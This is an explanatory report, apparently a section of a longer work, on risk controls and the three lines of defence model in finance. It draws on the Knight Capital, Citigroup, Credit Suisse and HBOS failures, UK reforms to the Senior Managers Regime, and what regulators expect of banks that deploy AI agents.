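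The phone company can prevent this more easily than Credit Suisse could, because it doesn't risk losing a major client when it tightens its own agent's limit. Credit Suisse had the right to demand more margin but was afraid of losing Archegos if it did. The phone company's software can restore the £20,000 limit automatically at a set hour. An extension would then need a new request to someone outside customer service, who should see how many extensions came before it. After the second or third, the company should either refuse or treat the higher limit as a permanent change and review it fully.

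An alert also needs a default outcome. For example, if nobody deals with an alarm about credits to newly opened accounts within two hours, the agent could be required to get a supervisor's approval for each credit. It could still answer customers and prepare credits for approval. This disrupts less work than blocking the agent entirely, so managers have less reason to switch the rule off.

Customer service could also get around the limit by changing how the company measures it, as Credit Suisse did with the milder crash test. If the team wants the alarm to ignore credits under £10, or to count only some new accounts, the company should treat that as an exception with its own owner and expiry date. If the team is right that the alarm is faulty, someone should repair it by a fixed date, and staff should keep answering its alerts until then.

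## Knight Capital and Citigroup: controls on automated trading

Credit Suisse's staff had months to act on Archegos's breaches, but a firm that trades by computer may have only minutes. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent faulty orders for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London accidentally entered an order to sell $444 billion of shares, and the bank's systems sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. These are the closest precedents in finance for an AI agent that acts faster than people can review its work.

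### Knight's eighth server

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled without admitting or denying them. The fault began in a program called SMARS, which sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled each customer's order. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

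The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, they started the old function, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it when an order was complete.

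In this way 212 small customer orders became more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some shares and having sold about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had received a warning of the fault. From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff about some orders for pre-market trading. The emails mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The firm had almost an hour and a half to find the fault, but apparently nobody was responsible for checking the emails.

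Once trading began, the unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. The orders continued because Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent them. The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened, and it did not display limits or raise automatic alerts. Senior staff saw the account growing at the market open but could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Knight knew how to build a better control, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit.

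Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the problem while SMARS was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

### The US market access rule and Knight's review of itself

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010. The market access rule (17 CFR § 240.15c3–5, 2011) applies to brokers that can send orders to an exchange. A broker must have controls that reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, or that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

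These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker cannot let customers run the limits on their own trading. The one exception is that a broker may sign over certain regulatory checks, but not financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better. The first broker remains responsible for those checks.

Some brokers have broken this part of the rule by relying on suppliers. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that used outside tools without understanding how they worked, or let a trading venue set their financial thresholds. A company that buys an AI agent could easily do the same. The phone company, for example, would own the risk but not control it if it had to ask the supplier to change its agent's £50 limit.

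The rule does not specify which department inside the broker should be in charge of the controls. Knight had exclusive control of SMARS but had not put adequate limits in it.

Knight's compliance department started an assessment before the rule took effect in July 2011 and carried it out with business and technology staff. They concluded that the firm complied, but they had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The list was also incomplete, and staff took almost a year to add one trading desk that had recently made erroneous trades.

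Later reviews had the same gap. A supervisory control group did much of the review work, but a senior member of the business unit had to approve it. It is strange for the people under review to sign off the reviewer's work, though the SEC does not allege that anyone in the business suppressed a finding. Staff also disagreed about whether some reviews required them to judge the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed.

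In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a Knight desk left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The firm later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

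### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of European shares through a "basket", a single instruction covering many stocks, to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the order system's box for the number of index units instead of the box for the basket's value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

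The trader checked the total, but in a field that depended on a price feed. The feed was down that morning, a UK bank holiday, so the system filled in a price of minus one. The field then showed minus 58 million, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which stop an order outright, and soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The basket produced 711 warnings of both kinds in one pop-up window, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest. The hard blocks still stopped 58 of the orders, but the trader then confirmed the remaining $196 billion by clicking "OK" in a second window.

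| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system refused others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The same system suspended others after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth less than $1.3 billion, so most passed. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank never extended it to London, where the desk had only a soft block on the total, at $100 million. Because of the missing price data, its warning was that the system could not find the basket's value,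 and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it.

A second hard block, which rejected any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, could also have stopped the whole basket. But in London it covered orders that went straight to the market, not orders that went through the bank's trading algorithm, as the basket did.

Unlike Knight's software, the algorithm was set to spread each order over the rest of the day. This limited the damage, because the algorithm sent only small slices to the exchanges in the first few minutes.

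Citigroup also had staff monitoring its own orders, but the desk that normally did this was short-staffed because of planned leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. Eight minutes later, the system produced 284 alerts in about six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The covering desk did not escalate them. Its staff were busy with clients who wanted to know why the market was falling, and they checked the newswires for an explanation.

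A separate risk and controls team also monitored trading, but its system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The trader noticed an odd figure in another risk system, traced it to the basket and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10. The risk and controls team did not email the covering desk until 9:31. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

A broad index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined Citigroup's London subsidiary £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's enforcement action was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it.

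### Approvals that the software did not require

Citigroup's second and third lines had identified poor monitoring of soft blocks before the 2022 error. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an internal audit from August 2020, which found that managers of other share-trading desks did not monitor traders' overrides of soft blocks, including in the order system later involved in the error. The auditors warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market. The compliance function reported the lack of monitoring again that October.

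Monitoring the overrides could have shown the bank, years before the 2022 error, that traders were used to dismissing the warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the desk that later made the $444 billion error closed a similar pop-up without spotting a real problem, and explained that it appeared often because of faulty data. Monitoring would not have stopped the trader in 2022, because a manager would have seen the override too late.

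In another part of the business, Citigroup did not enforce its rule on who could change a limit. Traders changed the maximum trade size in a price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021. A risk and compliance council was supposed to approve these changes, but the traders did not know this and the software let them make the changes without approval. The council therefore never saw the changes and could not challenge them. Only 31 were increases, so the traders were not steadily loosening the limit.

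A firm can also disable a control by accident. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff turned off a check that another system already performed, and a software bug disabled several other checks with it. Four months later the bank's software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one client's trade, more than a million in total. The exchange noticed the problem first, because the bank's monitoring teams were relying on notifications from a control that was no longer running.

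At Citigroup, the business set the thresholds for its mandatory trading controls and had to justify each one every year. A second-line team was then supposed to challenge its reasons. An outside reviewer who examined the 2021 round did not always find evidence that the team had done so. The business had also failed to notice that its records gave the wrong figure for one limit.

### What British regulators expect

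The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (2018) published its supervisory statement *Algorithmic Trading* almost four years before the $444 billion basket was entered. The regulator asks firms to name owners who are accountable for each algorithm's use and performance, and an owner for each risk control. Before a firm approves an algorithm, every relevant function must sign off the risks that concern it, and a team that did not develop the algorithm must test it. A firm should not be able to avoid a strict review by splitting one large change into several small ones.

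The firm must also keep an inventory of its risk controls. Each entry should include:

- the risk that the control addresses, and whether it only sends an alert or changes what the algorithm does;
- who receives any automatic alerts, and when;
- the current setting, and how far staff can move it without authorisation;
- who has authority to change the setting, and who owns the control.

At Knight, whoever filled in such an entry for the Power Peg emails would have had to say who read them. At Citigroup, comparing the New York and London inventories could have shown that London lacked a hard block on the basket's value. But an inventory helps only if it is accurate and someone uses it, and Citigroup's records omitted some controls and misnamed others.

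The PRA wants the risk function to have real power over algorithmic trading, including the authority to restrict it or impose extra limits. Group Risk at HBOS had no such veto. If the risk function owns a control in the traders' systems but cannot change its setting directly, the firm needs a policy naming who will change it on the function's instruction. Internal audit must include algorithmic trading in its plans.

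Firms also need "kill switches" that stop trading until a person decides to restart it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after Brexit, separately requires firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. The PRA asks firms to test how fast their procedure works.

The same regulation's chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires both the trader in charge and either the risk function or another independent team to monitor trading in real time. The independent monitors must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader. Citigroup set up its risk and controls team in 2018 to meet the requirement for independent monitoring, and classed it as first line. A team can therefore be independent of a trader without belonging to the second line. In this case, the team's first-line status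 probably mattered less than the filter that hid most of the alerts from it.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that some firms still had not clearly defined or documented who owned their controls, and that some compliance staff did not understand the technology well enough to challenge it. The review examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All of them had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and most had complete inventories of their algorithms.

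### Challenge has to come before the order

The second line can do much more before trading starts, when it can approve the thresholds and make the business prove that they work. A risk officer who first hears of a bad order at 9:31, a minute after the market opens, is too late to prevent it.

To approve a threshold, the second line needs to know the largest order the business has good reason to send. After the error, Citigroup gave the London desk a hard block of $4 billion on the whole basket, the same as in New York. That is almost 70 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken $3 billion basket could still pass. The bank also cut the limit on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, which makes such a mistake less likely to pass in full. The desk may sometimes need to trade very large baskets, but the second line should ask for the reason in writing and check how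 often this happens.

It should also ask which blocks can be soft. A soft block is useful when unusual orders are often legitimate and the trader has time to think. It is a poor defence against a disastrous order, especially if the trader sees the same window every day. A hard block that is too tight stops legitimate orders and gives staff a reason to get the limit raised. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, the bank reasonably raised this limit to 15%. It then left it there for more than two years, much as Credit Suisse had left its exceptions for Archegos in place.

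The business can then test the controls by sending a deliberately wrong order through a copy of the whole system. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, so it never learned what would happen if a trader overrode the first system's soft blocks and the order moved to the next system. The second line should choose some of the errors to test, since the people who built a control tend to test for the mistakes they already had in mind.

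The phone company's agent needs the same preparation. Suppose it misreads a list of network faults and decides to credit 5,000 customers £40 each. Every credit is below the £50 limit, just as most of the orders in Citigroup's basket were below the limit for a single stock. The daily limit of £20,000 would stop the agent after 500 credits, but only if the software refuses the next one. If the software only emails the customer service team, the agent could pay out the full £200,000 before anyone reads the message. A compliance officer can check this before launch by giving the agent a false list of faults in a test copy of the billing system.

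The company could also limit the agent to £2,000 of credits an hour, which would give a supervisor most of a working day to notice the mistake before the total reached £20,000. The limit would delay some valid credits after a storm, but customers can usually wait a few hours for a credit on their next bill.

### Actions without a number to limit

Trading is unusually easy to control in this way. Every order has a price and a quantity, so software can compare it with a limit in a fraction of a second. Many of an agent's actions have no such numbers. A spending limit would not stop the phone company's agent from wrongly telling a customer that she can leave her contract for free, or from giving her new address to a former partner who is pretending to be her.

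Permissions can prevent some of these errors. Besides numerical limits, the market access rule requires a broker to block orders in any security that it or its customer is not allowed to trade. The phone company could likewise deny its agent access to home addresses, but the agent has to talk about contracts to do its job. The company would need another program or a person to judge what the agent wrote, and either could be wrong.

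Testing is also less conclusive for an AI agent than for fixed code. Power Peg's fault was in fixed code, and the SEC thought that a retest in 2005 could have found it. An AI agent can answer the same complaint correctly one day and wrongly the next. The second line would have to see results from many test conversations and agree with the business how many wrong answers about contracts it would accept. Some errors also can't be reversed. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, at a heavy loss, but the phone company could not take back an address once it had been given out. The second line would therefore have to decide which errors are too serious to allow at all.

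## Remedies proposed for the three lines model after the financial crisis

HBOS, Credit Suisse and Citigroup all had three lines of defence when their controls failed. After the bank failures of 2007–2009, critics asked whether the model itself was part of the problem. They and others proposed several remedies, one of which became UK law.

### What the critics objected to

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards made the harshest criticism in *Changing banking for good* (2013). It noted that many banks had adopted the three lines with regulators' encouragement, and said the system "appears to have promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security". The Commission thought the system had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the front line. It also thought much of the system had become box-ticking,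 in which people followed a process without using judgement.

The Commission also objected to how senior bankers avoided blame. Many said they had not known what was happening below them. When they could not claim ignorance, they argued that everyone had taken the decision together, so no individual was at fault. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which a group commits the murder.

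Davies and Zhivitskaya described the same problem in 2018, in a line Schuett quotes: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A business manager may take more risk because a risk officer will review the deal, and the risk officer may review it less carefully because auditors will check it later. Zhivitskaya pointed out in 2015 that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. At Credit Suisse, for example, the business's risk unit apparently never told the credit risk department that dynamic margin would cost Archegos $3 billion.

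Arndorfer and Minto identify four weaknesses in the model, using examples from UBS and the French bank Société Générale. They begin with incentives in the first line, where business staff are supposed to control risks but banks have mostly paid them for making money. Before the crisis, UBS's investment bank built up large holdings of securities backed by US mortgages, and the reports that reached top managers were too general to show the size of the exposure. Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping bonuses small and paying none to a trader who has not met a control objective. They do not say how a bank should pay a trader who meets the objective but earns the bank nothing.

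The second weakness is that risk functions are often less independent than they look. Most formally report to the board but deal with senior management day to day, and over time their staff may come to think like the people they oversee.

Arndorfer and Minto also argue that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge complex work, since banks offer better pay and more senior posts in the first line. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year. The back office and risk control departments asked him about irregularities several times, but he lied and they did not challenge his answers forcefully enough. Better training might have helped staff see that the answers made no sense, but they would also have needed enough standing to keep asking.

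The last weakness is in audit planning. Internal auditors use a yearly risk assessment to choose what to examine, and that assessment depends heavily on their own experience. If they misjudge where the danger is, they spend the year auditing the wrong things. Arndorfer and Minto again cite UBS, but the example does not fit very well, because UBS's auditors did review the desk that traded the mortgage securities and found weak controls there. They then took months to finish the report. HBOS is a better example because its audit plan left out credit decisions.

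### One named executive for each duty

The Commission's main remedy was to assign every key responsibility in a bank to a specific senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or taking the decision in a committee. If regulators successfully acted against the bank for a failure, the executives concerned would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. The Commission also proposed a criminal offence of reckless management, and direct access to the board for the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit.

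In 2016 the UK introduced a version of this, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It applied to banks first and reached most regulated financial firms by 2021. Regulators approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm must also certify every year that other staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Parliament dropped the reversed burden of proof in 2016, so regulators must show that a manager did not take reasonable steps.

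Writing the statements can reveal a gap before it causes a loss. At Credit Suisse, the two co-heads of Prime Services each thought American swap clients were not his job. A bank that has to write down who is responsible for those clients should discover the disagreement. At the phone company, the head of customer service might sign a statement that covers the agent's £50 credit limit. After a loss, that person could not say that the compliance team had been watching the limit.

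The evidence on the regime's effects comes mostly from the opinions of people in the industry. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that the survey found more caution about risk at the top, with less evidence of change among other staff. The regime holds these managers to account, so they had some reason to describe themselves as more responsible. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) goes further and says the regime is widely regarded as having made firms safer, but the PRA helps to run the regime.

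Academic work is more mixed. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes an interview study in which some participants said managers took decisions more conscientiously and documented them better. Others said managers had become defensive, consulting lawyers and avoiding risk to protect themselves. Both could be true, since a manager who fears personal liability has good reason to keep careful records, which can protect the manager without improving the decision. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* (2022) warns that firms may come to treat compliance with the regime as proof of a sound culture, which would bring back the box-ticking that the Commission criticised. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, concludes that the regime is fit for purpose in principle but falls short in practice.

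The regime already applied to the UK companies of Credit Suisse and Citigroup during their failures of 2020–2022. Nobody can count the losses it prevented elsewhere, but these failures show that naming an executive does not guarantee that anyone will close a breach or read an alert.

The government is now cutting the regime back, and it and the regulators want to halve the burden. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms with many certified staff complained that they had to make thousands of individual assessments a year, and several said the certificate had become a formality.

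| Part of the regime | Current rule | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Regulators approve each appointment | For some posts, the firm vets the candidate and notifies the regulators |
| Statements of responsibilities | Legislation sets detailed requirements | Regulators set the requirements in their own rules |
| Certified staff | The firm issues a certificate every year | No formal certificate, but the firm still checks that staff are suitable |
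| Misconduct by most other staff | The firm reports disciplinary action for breaches of the conduct rules | The firm reports only cases that end in a final written warning or dismissal |

The regulators published their proposals in October 2026. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents them as support for growth. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of their compliance costs under the regime. The FCA also acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry about letting firms notify regulators of some appointments without seeking approval. The regulators plan to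 make the changes in the second half of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary law. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) page shows that the bill had passed the Lords and was in the Commons in late November.

These plans mostly keep the part of the regime that answers Davies and Zhivitskaya's objection, because senior managers will still have named duties. Some firms and other respondents told the Treasury that cutting too many senior manager posts could leave risks without a clear owner. The PRA is also wary of gaps. When a senior post falls vacant unexpectedly, a firm can fill it first and apply for approval within 12 weeks. Several respondents asked for about twice as long, but the PRA refused, partly because it feared firms would come to see the longer period as normal. Credit Suisse's temporary limits for Archegos show why that fear is reasonable.

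### Supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line

Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding a fourth line, made up of bank supervisors and external auditors (the outside accountants who check a company's published accounts). Both groups would stay outside the bank but have a defined role in its system of control.

The fourth line would work mainly by sharing information. Internal auditors would tell supervisors what they found, and supervisors would warn external auditors about problems that might affect the accounts. External auditors would report serious weaknesses to supervisors, who often lack the staff to look for themselves. At UBS, a supervisor in regular contact with the internal auditors might have heard about the weak controls on the mortgage desk and asked for the report months earlier.

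This remedy depends on people being free to share information. Arndorfer and Minto accept that more disclosure can backfire if it changes how people behave. For example, a trader may tell an internal auditor less if the answer will go to the supervisor. External auditors also need legal protection when they pass on a client's secrets, which the United States did not give them in 2015. Instead, a US bank had to inform its supervisor within 15 days of receiving its auditors' written report of a violation.

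The quality of external audits is another difficulty. Arndorfer and Minto cite a 2014 survey of inspections of audits at the most important financial institutions. Inspectors found shortcomings in the testing of internal controls in 27% of the audits they examined. The Parliamentary Commission had already complained that auditors failed to expose the risks banks were taking before the crisis.

Switzerland had for years relied on licensed audit firms to carry out on-site examinations of banks for its regulator, FINMA. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found significant weaknesses in Swiss supervision and said FINMA should do more in-depth examinations of its own. The IMF also objected that the banks paid the auditors who examined them, and recommended paying the auditors from a fund financed by the banks and run by FINMA.

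A fourth line could also make the first three less careful. The Commission said that banks had appeared to "outsource their responsibility to the regulator", following their own narrow reading of its detailed rules and neglecting their spirit. If sharing responsibility among several people can mean that nobody takes it, adding two more groups may not help. Schuett reports that Davies and Zhivitskaya found little interest in structural change among firms or regulators.

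Most companies that run AI agents could not copy this remedy. No supervisor examines the phone company's internal controls as closely as bank supervisors examine a bank's. Its external auditor looks for errors large enough to distort the accounts, and would probably not notice a few thousand pounds of wrong credits.

### The 2020 revision of the model

The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in 2020 and dropped "of defence" from its name. The new version describes roles and how they relate to each other. Management has both first-line and second-line roles. The first line provides products and manages their risks, while the second helps manage those risks by offering expertise and support and by monitoring and challenging the first. A company can blend these two roles or keep them separate, but internal audit stays independent of management.

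This is a more realistic account of the way many companies work. If a small firm has one team that both builds a control and advises on risk, the firm can say so openly. A risk officer who helps design a product can also raise a problem while it is still easy to fix.

The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Evolution reassessing our lines of defence* defends the model as a way to start a discussion. It concedes that one model may never fit every organisation, and argues that disagreements over who is responsible can be healthy. That is true if someone then settles them. HBOS's internal reviews reported confusion about roles in 2006 and 2008, but the gap in its loan checks remained.

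The revision also lets each company decide what powers the second line has. Group Risk at HBOS could have described its work as expertise, support, monitoring and challenge while still having no veto. Blending the roles may also weaken the challenge, because a risk officer who spent months helping to design an agent's permissions will find it awkward to call them unsafe.

### Risk staff inside the business

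Banks can also place risk specialists in business units. These specialists see deals early and learn how the products work, which should reduce the skills gap that Arndorfer and Minto described.

The drawback of placing risk staff in the first line is that they may lose their independence. Enterprise Risk (2020) reports interviews in which risk professionals called interpretations of the three lines "fluid" and "messy". The interviewees found it hard to keep these staff independent, partly because the first line knew more than the second. Some also said that first-line staff did not think of themselves as a line of defence and just got on with their work.

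HBOS and Credit Suisse both had risk staff inside the business. At HBOS, their pay depended on the results of the division they were supposed to restrain, and Credit Suisse put a former salesman in charge of the unit that monitored his own client. Citigroup's risk and controls team was also in the first line, but it did not report to the traders it monitored. Who appoints these staff, who sets their pay and who can dismiss them probably matter more than which line they belong to.

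If the phone company seated a risk specialist with the customer service team, she would soon notice that supervisors approve large credits in a few seconds. Someone in a distant compliance department might never learn this. But she may not report it if the head of customer service decides her bonus. The company could have the chief risk officer set her pay and require that officer's consent before anyone moves her to another job. Somebody outside the team should still check her work, because she would work every day with people she might have to report.

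### What studies have found

The 2015 and 2021 surveys of internal auditors showed that the model is popular. They provide little evidence about whether it reduces risk, because banks with weak and strong risk functions could both have answered yes.

Schuett found no high-quality study of that question, but he found some research on parts of the model. One survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units within the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. This is modest support for internal audit, because perceived risk can fall without any change in actual risk. Other studies found that internal audit strengthens internal controls and helps prevent and detect fraud.

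A 2022 study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark comes closer to testing the whole model. Companies that followed first- and second-line practices more closely had better financial results, but this may be because well-run companies are better at both. Good profits are also not evidence of low risk, since HBOS was profitable until shortly before it failed.

Schuett suggests that better evidence is missing partly because researchers cannot randomly assign banks to different ways of organising risk work, and because "three lines" means different things at different banks. Scholars may also study profits because that is what most companies care about.

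### A bad model or bad execution

Defenders of the model blame banks for its poor results. In *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, Daisley, McGuire and colleagues argue that its foundations are sound and that banks have adopted it half-heartedly, with predictably poor results. They work for Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, and consultancies earn money by helping banks carry out such models better, though that does not make the argument wrong. Many risk managers seem undecided. Risk.net's *The three lines of defence* reports that the same people at one London conference called the model both "perfect" and "hugely flawed".

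Schuett treats both continued scandals and the three lines model's popularity as weak evidence of how well it works, because poor implementation could explain the scandals and firms may keep using the model out of habit. He proposes the model for AI companies and argues that they should ask how to implement it well, since its effect probably depends mostly on that.

Anyone can blame poor execution after any loss, so testing the claim would require someone to define good execution in advance. Bank supervisors are in the best position to do this because they see inside many banks. They could record whether each risk function can stop a trade, how long breached limits stay open, and whether anyone outside the business judges its decisions, then compare losses several years later. If the banks that scored well lost much less, the model would be sound and the others would need to apply it properly.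 If the high scorers failed about as often as the rest, the design would more likely be at fault.

Supervisors could also check whether each function had done its assigned job before a failure. At HBOS, nobody would have independently judged the loans even if every function had done its job, which suggests a fault in the design. Credit Suisse looks more like bad execution, because the business was responsible for bringing Archegos back under its limits and did not. But the bank had set no deadline for fixing a breach, so its design was also partly at fault.

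The model's defenders probably concede too little. The model works only if the second line has skill, independence and real authority, and a bank can adopt the three lines without providing any of these. It is fair to criticise the model for leaving them optional when so many well-funded banks fail to provide them. That is a reason to add specific powers and deadlines while keeping the division of duties. No critic has shown that an alternative works better. Arndorfer and Minto found no studies that directly addressed a four-line model, and even Davies and Zhivitskaya called the three lines "the most carefully articulated risk management system that has so far been developed".

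The UK's changes to the Senior Managers Regime could provide some evidence about one of the remedies. Banks came under the regime in 2016 and many other firms only later, so researchers could compare how misconduct rates changed in the two groups between those dates. They could do the same after 2027 if about 139,000 people no longer need certificates. They would have to be careful with the data, because firms that monitor their staff well will find more misconduct. Firms would also report fewer disciplinary cases under the proposed rules, so the number of reports could fall even if behaviour got worse.

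## Banks deploying AI agents: what supervisors ask of each function

Supervisors already expect banks to divide risk work among business units, risk functions and internal audit, so a bank that deploys an AI agent has to divide the work of managing the agent's risks in the same way. In 2026 the UK's FCA told firms that their existing duties apply when an agent acts, while the US banking agencies rewrote their main guidance on models and left agents out.

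### How far banks have got

The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that in December 2025 British banks were ahead of European rivals in trials of customer-facing agents, partly because the FCA offered firms a protected setting for experiments. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the FCA thought firms were moving from experiments to deployment.

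The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, described a slightly earlier stage. In a report quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2026), the OCC wrote that banks "may consider expanding" their use of agents for material financial decisions, which suggests that such use was still limited in May.

The best-known figures are forecasts. The Star cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial services firms would be using AI agents by the end of 2026. Gartner also expected companies across all industries to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs and unclear business value.

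Banks' claims about their use of AI agents are hard to check. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to treat them with caution, because the industry has no clear definition of an agent and no agreed way to measure the return on one. A bank with one agent that sorts documents and a bank with a hundred agents that make loans could both say they use agents. It would be more useful to know how many of a bank's agents can move money or change a customer's account without a person's approval. A bank needs a list of these agents anyway, since its auditors can't examine agents they don't know about.

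*The pressure to scale AI is on. Is the oversight ready?* (Wong, 2026) describes growing pressure on banks to put AI into production at scale. Business units usually feel such pressure first. At HBOS, ambitious growth targets gave the lending divisions a reason to resist Group Risk, and a target for the number of agents deployed could have a similar effect.

### What the FCA expects

The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. It relies on existing rules and prefers to give firms flexibility. But the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

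The FCA's *AI in financial services* (19 October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, and its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) deals with agents specifically. According to Albu, firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create, and what controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". According to O’Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers.

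Suppose a bank lets an agent raise customers' credit card limits by up to £1,000. The agent reads a customer's request, looks up her income and spending, runs the bank's credit-scoring model and decides. The bank would have to show that it knows the agent can lend without a person's approval and might lend to someone already struggling with debt. It would also need a control that stops the agent quickly if it starts approving almost everyone.

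The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and the firm stays responsible even if a supplier built the agent.

The FCA places these duties on the firm and its senior managers, and the firm has to divide the work. A bank with three lines would probably do it like this:

- The credit card business owns the £1,000 limit and explains why the agent needs that much freedom.
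- Risk and compliance challenge the limit before launch, and afterwards check whether customers are coming to harm.
- Internal audit tests whether the controls work, including under stress, such as a surge of requests in a recession.
- The board decides how much lending it will allow without a person's approval.

Another bank could put the checks on customer harm inside the card business and still comply. That flexibility suits banks of different sizes, but it can leave a gap like the one at HBOS, where each of two functions thought the other was judging loans.

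Firms also don't know how much evidence will satisfy the FCA. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins says firms have found it hard to apply the existing rules to new uses of AI, and advises them to compare each use with the October examples before supervisors ask. But David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, says in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

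The industry is partly responsible for this. In November 2025 the banks' trade association, UK Finance (2025), argued against introducing guidance prematurely and wanted any expectations for agents to address specific points of genuine uncertainty. The level of evidence expected from a senior manager is one such point, and the Treasury Committee had specifically asked for guidance on it.

### Agents that belong to the customer

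A bank may also have to deal with agents it does not run, such as a customer's personal agent that asks for a higher card limit or pays her bills. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. Firms should also consider whether to accept a payment that an agent orders, and who would be liable if it went wrong.

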